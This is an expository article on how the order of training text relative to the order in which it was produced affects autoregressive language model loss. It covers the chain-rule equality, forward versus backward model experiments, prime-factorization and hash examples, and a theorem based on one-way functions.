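# When training text runs in the opposite order to the process that produced it

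## Text order, production order and the chain rule

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most large language models are autoregressive, which means developers train them to predict each piece of a document from the pieces before it. A document's text order is the order in which its parts appear, and its production order is the order in which those parts came about. In several common kinds of writing, the two orders are nearly opposite.

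Readers of a scientific paper get the title first, then the abstract, introduction, methods, results and discussion. Montagnes, Montagnes and Yang (2021), in *Finding your scientific story by writing backwards*, advise authors to settle their main conclusions first, then write the results, methods, discussion, introduction, abstract and finally the title. Even the questions that close the introduction come late, because authors derive them from the answers. *How to Write a Pathology Research Paper*, a primer for residents, advises leaving the abstract until last.

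A newspaper's election report usually gives the result first, then the races that decided it, and then the background, although the votes in each race came before the total. Published US Supreme Court decisions put a summary, called the syllabus, before the opinion. The Court's Reporter's Office prepares the syllabus, according to the US Government Publishing Office's page *Supreme Court Slip Opinions*. In *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2022), the Court's 15th Reporter of Decisions recalls that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg often added facts and reasoning to the syllabuses for her opinions, while Justices John Paul Stevens and Antonin Scalia often suggested ways to shorten them.

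Production order can mean the order in which the work was done or the order in which it was written up. In the laboratory the methods came before the results, but an author who follows the advice of Montagnes and colleagues writes the results first. For prediction, it mostly matters which part determines the other. A table of measurements determines its average, but many different tables have the same average. The function from the inputs to the result, here averaging, is called the forward map. The inverse map goes from the result back to the inputs, and it may allow several possible inputs or be hard to compute.

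Suppose the abstract of a clinical trial paper reports a 34% fall in infections. An autoregressive model predicts the title first, with no context, so it can only spread probability over the titles that papers tend to have. At the abstract, its context includes the title, which names the drug and the disease, but no patient data, so it has to base the probability of "34" on how large such effects usually are. The introduction is easier to predict because the abstract has already given the topic and the finding. In the methods, the model has to predict a design that could have led to that finding. When the results section repeats the 34%, the model can copy it from the abstract. The table of infections in each group is harder to predict, because its counts must agree with the percentage already given. To predict them well, the model has to work backwards from the percentage to counts that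 could have produced it. If the table had come first, the model could have calculated the percentage with simple arithmetic.

### Tokens and loss

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

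Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after "I really like". The average score over all positions is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69 nats, one in a hundred gives 4.61 nats, and certainty gives zero. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

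Loss also measures compression. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) note in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* that the expected total loss on a text is the number of nats needed to store it with a code built on the model's probabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Pachocki wants AI developers to compare their models by loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss on a fixed set of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, based on OpenAI's figures for 13 models.

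Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that scores vary with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the dataset. For the same reason, a forward and a backward model can be compared only if both predict the same tokens of the same texts.

### The same total in either order

Split a document into two parts, x and y. The probability of the whole document is the probability of x times the probability of y given x. One can equally start from y, and the whole document is no more or less probable for that. In logarithms:

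log p(x) + log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log p(x | y)

For two parts x and y, the chain rule gives log p(x) + log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log p(x | y). The term p(y | x) is a conditional, and p(x | y) is its reverse conditional. Negating both sides turns each into a total loss.

Suppose q makes up one in a thousand letters of English text, u makes up 28 in a thousand, and u follows every q. A predictor that knows these frequencies and reads "qu" forwards has a loss of 6.91 nats on the q and none on the u. If it reads backwards, its loss is 3.58 nats on the u and 3.33 on the q, since only one u in 28 follows a q, and the total is again 6.91. Let x be a court's syllabus and y its opinion. The left side of the equation describes the printed order, in which a predictor has to guess the gist of a ruling before seeing any of the argument for it. The right side describes the order of writing, in which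 the opinion comes first and has a high loss, and the summary has a much lower loss because the opinion already contains most of its content.

The rule extends to any number of tokens and to any factorization order, the order in which a sequence's probability is split into one prediction per token. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* by writing each conditional probability as a fraction. Each fraction is the joint probability of the tokens so far, including the new one, divided by the joint probability of the tokens without it. When the fractions are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the complete text. This holds for any token order, so a perfect predictor, one whose probabilities match the true ones, has the same total loss forwards, backwards or in any fixed scramble.

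### Eighty-one multiplications

Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate the equality with a language small enough to count by hand. It consists of the 81 expressions A × B = CD, such as 3 × 4 = 12, where A and B run from 1 to 9 and C and D are the two digits of the product, with a leading zero if needed (2 × 3 = 06). All 81 are equally likely, and the signs × and = add no information because their positions are fixed.

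In forward order, the 3 and the 4 are each one of nine equally likely digits, so each has a surprisal of ln 9, about 2.2 nats. The product then follows with certainty, so its surprisal is zero.

In reverse order, the final 2 comes first. Of the 81 products, twelve end in 2: four are 12 (2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3), and 02, 32, 42 and 72 arise in two ways each. The surprisal of the 2 is therefore ln(81/12), about 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve products have a 1 before the 2, so the surprisal of the 1 is ln(12/4), or 1.10. The four remaining expressions each have a different second factor, so the surprisal of the 4 is ln 4, or 1.39. After that, the first factor can only be 3.

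| Token | Read forwards | Read backwards |
|---|---|---|
| A = 3 | 1 in 9: 2.20 nats | certain: 0 |
| B = 4 | 1 in 9: 2.20 nats | 1 in 4: 1.39 nats |
| C = 1 | certain: 0 | 4 in 12: 1.10 nats |
| D = 2 | certain: 0 | 12 in 81: 1.91 nats |
| Total | about 4.4 nats | about 4.4 nats |

The terms cancel here as they do in the proof by Luo and colleagues, since 81/12 × 12/4 × 4 = 81, and ln 81 is 4.39. The backward loss is divided differently in other expressions. For 5 × 5 = 25, nine products end in 5 and only one of them is 25, so each digit of the product contributes 2.2 nats and the factors add none.

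The equality is specific to logarithmic loss, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out. The number of correct guesses can differ between the two directions. Averaged over the 81 expressions, a perfect predictor that always outputs the most likely digit gets 2.22 of the four digits right when predicting forwards and 1.95 when predicting backwards.

The two orders also require different computations, even though their totals are equal. Only a predictor that can multiply achieves the zeros in the forward column. One that spread its probability evenly over all ten digits for both C and D would have a total 4.6 nats higher. To match the backward column, a predictor needs to know how often products end in each digit, and then which pairs of factors make 12.

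### Why real models depart from the equality

The entropy rate, the long-run loss per token that no predictor can beat, is the same for a stationary stream of text and for its reversal. This is the sound part of the argument in *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025), which comes close to concluding that the direction of training cannot matter. Sahasrabudhe also offers a theorem that training on reversed text is the same problem up to a relabelling, and infers that matched forward and backward runs should have indistinguishable learning curves.

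That inference fails because the proof reverses the network's causal mask, which hides later tokens, along with the text. The network still predicts each word from the words that preceded it in the original, so the theorem describes forward training with the positions renumbered. A model that learns backwards has to predict "I" from "really like chocolate", which is a different function and may be harder to learn. Sahasrabudhe ran no experiments, but Luo and colleagues trained 27 small models in different orders and found departures from equality.

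Papadopoulos and colleagues express a model's expected loss as the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor, plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy is the same in both directions, so any difference in expected loss between a forward and a backward model comes entirely from the divergence, which reflects what each model failed to learn.

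Limited computing power is one cause. A network does a fixed amount of computation per token, which may be enough for the forward map but not for its inverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but factoring their product is, as far as anyone knows, very hard, even though the product contains the same information as the pair of primes. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish functions that a network of a given size cannot represent from functions that it could represent but has trouble learning.

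For the learnable cases, limited data can make direction matter. If there are only 81 expressions, a network can train on each one thousands of times and memorize them all, so direction makes no difference. When the possible expressions far outnumber those in the training set, the network has to learn a rule, and the rule for one direction may take more examples to learn than the rule for the other. Very short contexts should also show almost no gap between directions, because they contain little to learn beyond which tokens are adjacent.

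The model is also trained in only one direction. A forward model's probabilities imply a reverse conditional, but someone has to compute it. For the 81 expressions, one could run the model on every pair of factors and keep the pairs that lead to 12. For ordinary documents, one would have to sum over every text that could have come before, and Luo and colleagues call even an approximation by sampling infeasible for large corpora. Prompting the model with "12 =" does not help, because the model then predicts what follows a text that begins with "12 =", and no expression in the training set begins that way. The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer the question that starts from B.

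### Loss, available questions and learned structure

A change in text order can have three effects, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Text order could affect the loss that a model reaches and the conditionals that a user can query afterwards. If one model is trained forwards and another backwards on the 81 expressions until both are perfect, both reach a loss of 4.39 nats per expression. The forward model completes "3 × 4 =" in a single pass, and the backward model gives the factors of 12 with the right probabilities. Each needs the roundabout calculation above to do the other's task, and the loss figures don't show this difference.

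The remaining effect is on the model's internal structure, meaning the functions its network learns to compute. *BayesPrompt* (2026), a paper on building readable prompts, relies on a backward model and describes it as an independently trained network with its own attention patterns and internal representations. Two models can differ in structure even if they share a direction, a loss and a set of answerable questions. One forward model might store the 81 products as a table while another multiplies by a general procedure. No score on the 81 expressions distinguishes them, so a researcher has to test them on products outside the set, such as 12 × 13, or examine the networks themselves.

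## Whole texts read backwards

The most direct test of text order is to reverse whole documents. Researchers train one model on ordinary text and an identical model on the same text from end to beginning, then compare their losses. A perfect predictor would have the same loss in both directions, so any lasting difference comes from what the models failed to learn. Reversing every token in a trial report puts its tables before its abstract, but also reverses the words within each sentence. These experiments therefore show how learnable ordinary text is backwards, and give only indirect evidence about whether a summary should come before its source.

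In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon made this comparison with a person instead of a model. The subject guessed text letter by letter, trying each letter until it was right, both forwards and backwards. Of 101 letters in each direction, the subject guessed 70 on the first try going forwards and 66 going backwards. Shannon said that the backward task felt much harder than those scores suggest, and noted that the entropy of short runs of letters is the same in both directions. A difference of four letters in 101 is well within chance, so the experiment could not show whether a gap exists.

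### Matched forward and backward models

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the first large controlled comparison of forward and backward language models. They took filtered web text in several languages, built a tokenizer for each language and cut the text into short stretches, with a marker at the start of each. For the backward model, they reversed the tokens within each stretch and put the marker at the other end. Both models had the same architecture and training settings, and received the same stretches in the same order. The main English and French models had a context of 256 tokens and trained on about 27 billion tokens.

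The reversal came after tokenization. *PTP* (2026), a paper on reconstructing prompts from a model's responses, explains that reversing the letters or words first can change where the tokenizer splits the text.

At 405 million parameters, the English loss was 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, a gap of 0.76%. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 2.65%. Smaller models had smaller gaps, and the smallest English model did slightly better backwards.

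| Parameters | English forward loss | English backward loss | French forward loss | French backward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 4.599 | 0.33% lower | 4.525 | 0.15% higher |
| 13.7 million | 4.064 | 0.10% higher | 3.964 | 0.63% higher |
| 22.0 million | 3.799 | 0.11% higher | 3.683 | 1.49% higher |
| 55.6 million | 3.416 | 0.26% higher | 3.293 | 1.64% higher |
| 162 million | 3.081 | 0.49% higher | 2.979 | 2.07% higher |
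| 405 million | 2.880 | 0.76% higher | 2.788 | 2.65% higher |

The French gap is the difference between perplexities of 16.2 and 17.5. The English gap is about a ninth of the forward model's gain from growing from 162 million to 405 million parameters, so direction matters much less than size. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so luck could account for part of a small gap. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked this in Greek, where four runs gave a gap of 2.46%, plus or minus 0.18 percentage points. They did not check the small English reversal at 4.9 million parameters this way.

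The gap also grew, as they had expected, when they lengthened the context from 16 tokens to 512. Forward models also had the lower loss in nine other languages. In German, Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, the gap widened between 405 million and 1.6 billion parameters, most of all in Vietnamese, from 1.67% to 2.81%. Arabic and Hebrew followed the same pattern. They are written from right to left, but the model still receives the words in the order people say them. Two older kinds of network, GRUs and LSTMs, also showed the gap once they were large enough, so it is not specific to transformers.

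The gap could have been an artifact of the tokenizer, which learns its vocabulary from forward text and might therefore favor forward prediction. To check this, Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed the French and Greek text letter by letter, built new tokenizers from the reversed text and trained both models again. The gap remained in the same direction and was about the same size. Luo and colleagues object that a retrained tokenizer produces different tokens, which breaks the conditions for the equality. They are right, but their objection affects only this check, because the main experiments used one tokenizer for both directions.

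In at least one exception, the backward model did slightly better. *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of how people produce speech, used 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. Perplexity was 39.3 forwards and 38.4 backwards, so the backward loss was about 0.6% lower. Small models on English web text also had gaps near zero, and conversation may have fewer of the long dependencies that seem to help forward models.

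### Why the inverse can be harder to learn

Papadopoulos and colleagues explain the gap by how many inputs each output depends on. They call a map sparse if each output depends on only a few inputs. The inverse of a sparse map usually isn't sparse. Arithmetic modulo 2 makes this easy to see, because the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Take four input bits and compute four output bits:

- y1 = x1
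- y2 = x1 + x2
- y3 = x2 + x3
- y4 = x3 + x4

No output depends on more than two inputs. To recover x4, add all four equations. On the right, x1, x2 and x3 each appear twice and cancel, which leaves x4. The full inverse is:

- x1 = y1
- x2 = y1 + y2
- x3 = y1 + y2 + y3
- x4 = y1 + y2 + y3 + y4

For example, if the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 0. Their sum modulo 2 is 1, which is the correct value of x4. The forward equations have seven terms on the right, and the inverse equations have ten. For 20 bits in the same pattern, the forward equations have 39 terms and the inverse equations have 210.

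A rule with many terms is hard to learn from examples. If all inputs are equally likely, any three of the y bits carry no information about x4, so a learner gets no partial reward for using some of them. If a text lists the x bits and then the y bits, a backward model has to predict x4 right after the y bits, which requires the full sum. The remaining predictions are easier, because x3 = y4 + x4, x2 = y3 + x3, and so on. One difficult bit can therefore account for the whole gap. Something similar happened when Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on 20-bit strings with a different sparse map: the backward model learned all but one bit, then went a long time without learning that one.

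They also tested the general claim on random 30-by-30 matrices of zeros and ones. The inverses were typically much denser, levelling off at about half ones. In another experiment, on 25-bit strings, models reached lower losses on sparser maps, although results for the sparsest maps varied a lot between runs.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest why human language should be sparse in the forward direction by imagining how changes to a language are taught. Alice and Bob share a language and both predict speech forwards. Alice wants to teach Bob a new variety by giving examples, and she can succeed only if the change is sparse for a forward predictor. Carol, an alien who knows the shared language but predicts it backwards, has to learn the corresponding change to the inverse, which is usually denser. The changes that spread are the ones Bob can learn, so the language comes to favour forward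 prediction. If some pattern were simpler in the opposite order, speakers would benefit from reversing it.

The experiments test one step of this argument. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a forward and a backward model on 20-bit strings until both were almost perfect, then flipped a few entries in the forward matrix and trained for 400 more steps. With six flipped entries, the forward loss was 0.367 and the backward loss 0.387, each with an uncertainty of about 0.014. With two flipped entries, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, too close to tell apart. The researchers did not measure sparsity in any human language, simulate speakers changing a language, or explain why the French gap is more than three times the English one. The gap's growth with context length fits the account, since longer contexts allow rules with more inputs, but it fits other explanations based on long-range structure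 equally well.

### Neuroscience papers in three orders

A slightly higher loss may not matter in use. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained forward and backward GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters on 20 years of neuroscience papers, about 1.3 billion tokens. For the backward models, they reversed the text letter by letter and built a separate tokenizer. They tested both kinds on BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts published in 2023. Each abstract is paired with a version in which neuroscientists changed the finding, for instance from "decreases" to "increases", while keeping the text coherent. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

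The backward models had higher perplexity at every size, both on held-out papers and on the BrainBench abstracts. They picked the real finding slightly more often than the forward models, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest models of both kinds beat the average of 171 human experts. A backward model can have higher perplexity without being less accurate because BrainBench compares two versions of one abstract under the same model. If the model's loss is somewhat higher on all text, both versions get a higher perplexity and most of the increase cancels.

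The perplexity comparison had two flaws, which Luo and colleagues corrected in their 2025 follow-up. The two models used separate tokenizers, so they predicted different tokens. The sequences also lacked a start marker, so the forward score omitted the first token and the backward score omitted the last. In the follow-up, all models shared one forward tokenizer, and each sequence began with a marker and filled the context window of 1,024 tokens. The 27 models covered three sizes and three orders, with three random starting points for each combination.

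Forward models still had lower perplexity. The average gap, measured in standard deviations of the text-by-text differences, was 0.19 at 124 million parameters, 0.42 at 355 million and 0.67 at 774 million. Mostly the same texts were hard in both directions, with a correlation above 0.99. On BrainBench neither direction had a significant advantage in accuracy, though with 200 items and a few models per condition, the test could miss a difference of a point or two. In the 2024 results, item difficulty for backward models had appeared to match difficulty for human experts less well than it did for forward models. That difference disappeared with the corrected setup, where the correlations with human difficulty were 0.12 for forward models and 0.10 for backward models.

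The remaining models trained on text shuffled in the same way for every sequence. *Backwards Compatible* (Luo and Love, 2025) illustrates this with "The cat sat on the mat", predicted in the order "sat", "The", "mat", "on", "the", "cat". The early words are harder to predict than usual, but "cat" is easier because it comes last, when the words on both sides of it are already known. For a perfect predictor, the easier later words would exactly offset the harder early ones.

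The trained models were far from this balance. At every size, their perplexity was more than two standard deviations higher than that of the forward models. A likely reason is that the previous word in ordinary text is always one step back, so a network can learn a single rule for using it. After a scramble of about a thousand positions, a word's neighbours may be hundreds of steps away, at a different distance for each position, and some of them come later. Reversed text keeps neighbours adjacent, which may be why it raises perplexity so little by comparison.

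Luo and colleagues trace the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens. Forward and backward models gave most weight to the nearest tokens and to those at the far end of the context. The shuffled models spread their attention more evenly, especially in the early and middle layers. All the networks began with nearly uniform attention, so these patterns come partly from the training order, but they do not establish what caused the higher loss. The shuffled models could not be tested on BrainBench because some of its abstracts do not fill the context window, which the fixed scramble requires.

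### Larger backward models

In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained matched forward and backward models on 350 billion tokens. With 2 billion parameters, the backward loss was 2.10% higher than the forward loss on one English dataset and 2.17% higher on another. With 8 billion parameters, it was 2.44% higher on the second dataset. The gap on that dataset was 0.051 nats per token at both sizes, so the percentage rose because the losses fell. These English gaps are about three times the 0.76% that Papadopoulos and colleagues found at 405 million parameters, but the two studies used different training text and model sizes, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

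The differences were much larger on multiple-choice tests. The backward models scored higher than the forward models on four of eleven tests at both sizes and on both datasets. At 8 billion parameters, the backward model scored 31.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the forward model scored 25.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, the backward model scored 49.2% and the forward model 71.6%.

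Zhang and colleagues changed the scoring method along with the direction, which complicates the comparison. They scored the forward model by the probability of each answer given the question, adjusted for length. They scored the backward model by the probability of the question given each answer, ignoring how probable the answer was on its own. The backward score avoids a known problem with forward scoring, in which an answer can lose because its probability is split among several wordings. They tried three scoring methods for the backward model, and this one usually worked best. Some of the backward model's advantage may therefore come from the scoring and not from what the model learned. Still, a forward model does not directly provide the probability of a question given an answer.

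In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code, alongside matching forward models. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, although the paper shows this only as a curve. At 7 billion parameters, the backward model scored 39.1% on a trivia test, compared with 57.3% for the forward model. On a programming test, the backward model scored 1.2% and the forward model 13.4%.

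These scores may understate the backward model's ability. In the test, the model received the reversed question first and had to produce reversed reasoning and then a reversed answer. Read in ordinary order, the resulting text gives the answer first, then the reasoning, then the question. Documents in that order are probably rare in the training text. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may be unfair to the model.

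The chain rule implies that the words before a token in a complete text give as much information about it, on average, as the words after it. This rules out the proposed explanation that reversed text has a higher loss because the preceding words are more informative.

The backward model was more useful as a check on forward models. Yin and colleagues trained it further on 100,000 mathematics examples, had forward models produce 64 solutions to each problem, and picked one using both the forward probability of the solution and the backward probability of the problem given the solution. With this method, a forward model called QwenMath solved 80.8% of 500 competition problems, compared with 78.0% for its single most direct answer and 73.9% for a random pick from the 64. They did not compare the method with verifiers trained to recognize correct solutions, so the result shows that the backward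 probabilities contain useful information, but not that they are the best source of it.

The main evidence against a general gap comes from *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter network from scratch on forward and reversed text together, and the two loss curves were almost identical. On a mixed English collection, more than half of the texts were easier to predict backwards, and this tendency was stronger in books and research papers than in web pages. They give no final losses, and a gap of 2% is easy to miss on a plotted curve. Because one network learned both directions, it could have used what it learned from forward text to predict reversed text. The result shows that the gap varies between texts and may depend on how training is set up, but it does not contradict the gaps found between separately trained models.

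### Whether the training objective is blind to direction

Sahasrabudhe cites the near-identical curves to support the claim that direction makes no difference to next-token training. That holds for a perfect predictor, but Sahasrabudhe also expects real models to show only small differences between directions, caused by tokenizers, special markers and similar details. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the same tokens and an equivalent marker in both directions, and the gap between directions for Greek was still more than ten times its measured uncertainty.

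Sahasrabudhe also proposes the time-reversal divergence, a measure of how directional a language is. It compares the probability of a text with the probability of the same words in reverse order. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) describes a related calculation in which a single forward model scores both versions. For example, "book a is This", the reverse of "This is a book", gets an extremely small probability.

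This divergence measures something different from the loss gap. If a text repeats the letters a, b, c forever, its reversal never occurs in the forward language, so the divergence is infinite. Yet each letter is as easy to predict from the one after it as from the one before it, so a model trained on the reversed text can predict it just as well. If the divergence were zero, forward and backward training would be the same problem and there could be no systematic gap. When it is positive, as it is for human languages, the gap depends on how hard the rules are to learn in each direction, which can only be measured by training models in both directions.

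## Results before the inputs that produced them: products, primes and hashes

Reversing ordinary text raises a model's loss by a few percent at most. Order can matter much more when a text gives a result before the inputs that produced it, and those inputs are hard to recover. One example is the product of two large primes, which is easy to compute but very hard to factor.

A hash function has a similar asymmetry. It turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called the hash. Computing the hash is quick, but with a good hash function the only practical way to recover the text is to guess texts and hash each one until the result matches.

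### Lists that are easier to write than to predict

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He is responding to the claim that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its two primes. Whoever made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what comes next. A list of hashes, each followed by the original text, has the same effect.

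A program can produce a believable list by choosing two primes, printing their product and then printing the primes. Predicting the list is harder because training scores the model on how much probability it gives to the particular primes in the text, which appear after their product.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes a program that secretly picks a phrase, prints its hash and then prints the phrase. Its output would be perfectly realistic, but it would be terrible at predicting real text, because it would assign all its probability to one hash and the text would almost always contain another. Training therefore favors a model that spreads its probability over the possible characters of the hash. When that model generates text, it produces a random string followed by an unrelated phrase.

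Another commenter objects that even a tiny improvement in the probability of the right answer, say from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, should count. This is correct for logarithmic loss, which would fall by 23 nats. But a good hash function may have no partial rule that would let a model raise the probability that much.

Ordinary writing has milder cases, such as murder mysteries. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from a talk by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The writer may choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but the reader gets the clues first, and a model that predicts the murderer's name has to infer it from them.

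### Whether training can reach the inverse

Replying to Yudkowsky, Tom Shlomi agrees that text order matters, because texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. Shlomi imagines a training set that lists the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs. A perfect predictor of that text could solve any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. The loss would reward such a predictor, but Shlomi thinks no feasible architecture and training process could produce one.

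Perfect prediction is probably out of reach even for text that already exists. A LessWrong commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that some web pages give worked examples of generating keys for RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. If such a page prints the product of two primes before the primes themselves, a perfect predictor would have to factor it.

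Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questions how much anyone can infer from the difficulty of the task. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the time is not impressive. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, adds that a system with limited resources would not devote much of them to a string that takes a great deal of computation to invert. People would also profit from predicting lottery numbers, but we can infer little about their intelligence from that.

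These replies do not refute the original point. Yudkowsky had said that models would not factor large numbers, and later explained in the discussion that the post was only meant to rebut the claim that models have a human-level ceiling. The disagreement is about what follows when the best possible score is unattainable. An ability can be useful for predicting a text even if no model acquires it, so the only way to find out what a model learns from such text is to train one.

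### Products of two primes

Papadopoulos and colleagues did this with a language in which every string contains two primes and their product. Both primes are below 100,000, and the smaller one, p, comes before the larger one, q. The product comes last, with its digits reversed. With four-digit numbers, for example, 19 × 23 = 437 becomes:

0019 × 0023 ↔ 73400000

The reversal helps the forward model because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so it is the easiest digit to calculate first, as in multiplication by hand. The researchers also wrote the multiplication sign as three tokens and the arrow as seven, which gives the model extra positions in which to compute. They generated 100 million strings with five-digit primes and trained one model in each direction, using the same 405-million-parameter design as for English and French.

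There are 9,592 primes below 100,000, which make about 46 million pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, a perfect predictor has a total loss of ln(46 million), or 17.64 nats, in either order. In forward order, where the primes p and q come before their product, the loss is 8.98 nats on p, 8.67 on q and none on the product. In backward order, the whole loss is on the product, because the product determines the primes.

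| Part of the string | Forward ideal | Forward model | Backward ideal | Backward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, the smaller prime | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| q, the larger prime | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total, in nats | 17.64 | 22.20 | 17.64 | 29.99 |

The forward model reached the ideal loss on both primes, so it had learned which five-digit numbers are prime. All 4.55 nats of its excess loss came from the product. Guessing two digits at random adds 4.61 nats, so the model predicted the product about as well as if it had got eight of the ten digits with certainty and guessed the other two.

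The backward model had a loss of 21.56 nats on the product, 3.92 more than the ideal. Treating all ten-digit strings as equally likely would give a loss of 23.03. Almost all of these products end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and small products are more common than large ones. A predictor that used only those two facts would have a loss of about 21.6 nats, so the model seems to have learned little else that distinguishes a product of two primes from other numbers.

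The loss on q shows how well the model could factor. Without the product, q has an entropy of 8.98 nats. With the product, the model's loss was 8.41, so it gained only 0.57 nats of information about q, less than one bit. It could have gained this without factoring. Since q is the larger prime, it must be greater than the square root of the product. If the product is 9 billion, for example, q must be above 94,868. If the primes are treated as evenly spread, the size of the product alone gives an average of about 0.58 nats of information about q, enough to account for the model's entire gain.

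Once q had appeared, the model predicted p almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.02 nats. Predicting p then amounts to dividing the product by q. The backward model divided far more accurately than the forward model multiplied, probably because p has only five digits. The first digits of the product and of q give the approximate size of p, and their last digits determine the last digits of p. The middle digits of a ten-digit product are harder to calculate because each depends on many digits of both factors.

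Reversing the order therefore changed which functions the model learned. The backward model learned to divide, which the forward model did not need to do, but it failed at factoring, the one step that the rest of the backward prediction depends on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute most of the gap between directions to factoring being harder than multiplication. For large primes, they argue, a network of reasonable size probably cannot represent the inverse, because such a network would be an efficient factoring algorithm. That argument does not settle the five-digit case, since an ordinary computer can factor a ten-digit product by trying each of the 9,592 primes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to find the first digit of q, so it cannot carry out thousands of divisions one after another. It could instead store a table of answers, and with 100 million strings drawn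 from 46 million pairs, most pairs probably appeared in training. The experiment shows that this model did not learn to factor from this much training, but it does not rule out that a network of that size could.

The researchers expect the gap to persist for longer primes. Larger models with more training should eventually learn to multiply, but they should still be able to infer very little about q from the product.

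### A theorem for learners with limited time

Finzi and colleagues proved that a gap between the two orders must exist under a standard cryptographic assumption about one-way functions, which are quick to compute but practically impossible to invert. A quick computation runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. A function is practically impossible to invert if every polynomial-time algorithm that tries to invert it on random inputs succeeds with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that also matches each string of n bits with exactly one string of n bits, so no information is lost.

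Ordinary entropy assumes a predictor with unlimited time. To describe one with limited time, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that can both score and generate data within a time limit. They choose the program for which its own length plus its expected loss is smallest. The expected loss of that program is the time-bounded entropy, written H_Poly when the limit is polynomial. (The program's length is the epiplexity, their measure of learned structure.)

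Let X be a random string of n bits, f a one-way permutation, and Y = f(X). For every constant c, once n is large enough:

H_Poly(Y) + H_Poly(X | Y) > H_Poly(X) + H_Poly(Y | X) + c log n

In words, a time-limited learner has a higher total loss if it reads the result before the input than if it reads the input first. The proof compares the terms one at a time, measuring loss in bits:

1. **The first part of the text.** X is completely random, so its loss is n bits. Because f matches strings one to one, Y is completely random too, and its loss is also n bits. H_Poly(X) and H_Poly(Y) are therefore equal, apart from a small constant.
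2. **The result, given the input.** A short program can compute f(X) and give the answer a probability of 1. H_Poly(Y | X) is therefore zero, again apart from a constant.
3. **The input, given the result.** Let φ be the probability that the best time-limited model gives to the correct X after seeing Y. Its expected loss is the average of log(1/φ). By Jensen's inequality, this is at least log(1/average φ).
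4. **The link to code-breaking.** The model can also generate samples. Someone who shows it Y and draws one sample gets the correct X with a probability equal to the average of φ. The model is therefore itself an algorithm for inverting f, and since f is one-way, the average of φ must be below 1/nᶜ. The loss on X must then be more than c log n.

Suppose n is 1,000 and no fast algorithm inverts f more than once in a billion attempts. The loss on X given Y is then at least 29.9 bits, while the loss on Y given X is almost zero. The theorem guarantees only a modest gap because it assumes that f is only modestly hard to invert. If no fast algorithm succeeded with probability above 2^(−n/2), the same proof would give a gap of at least n/2 bits.

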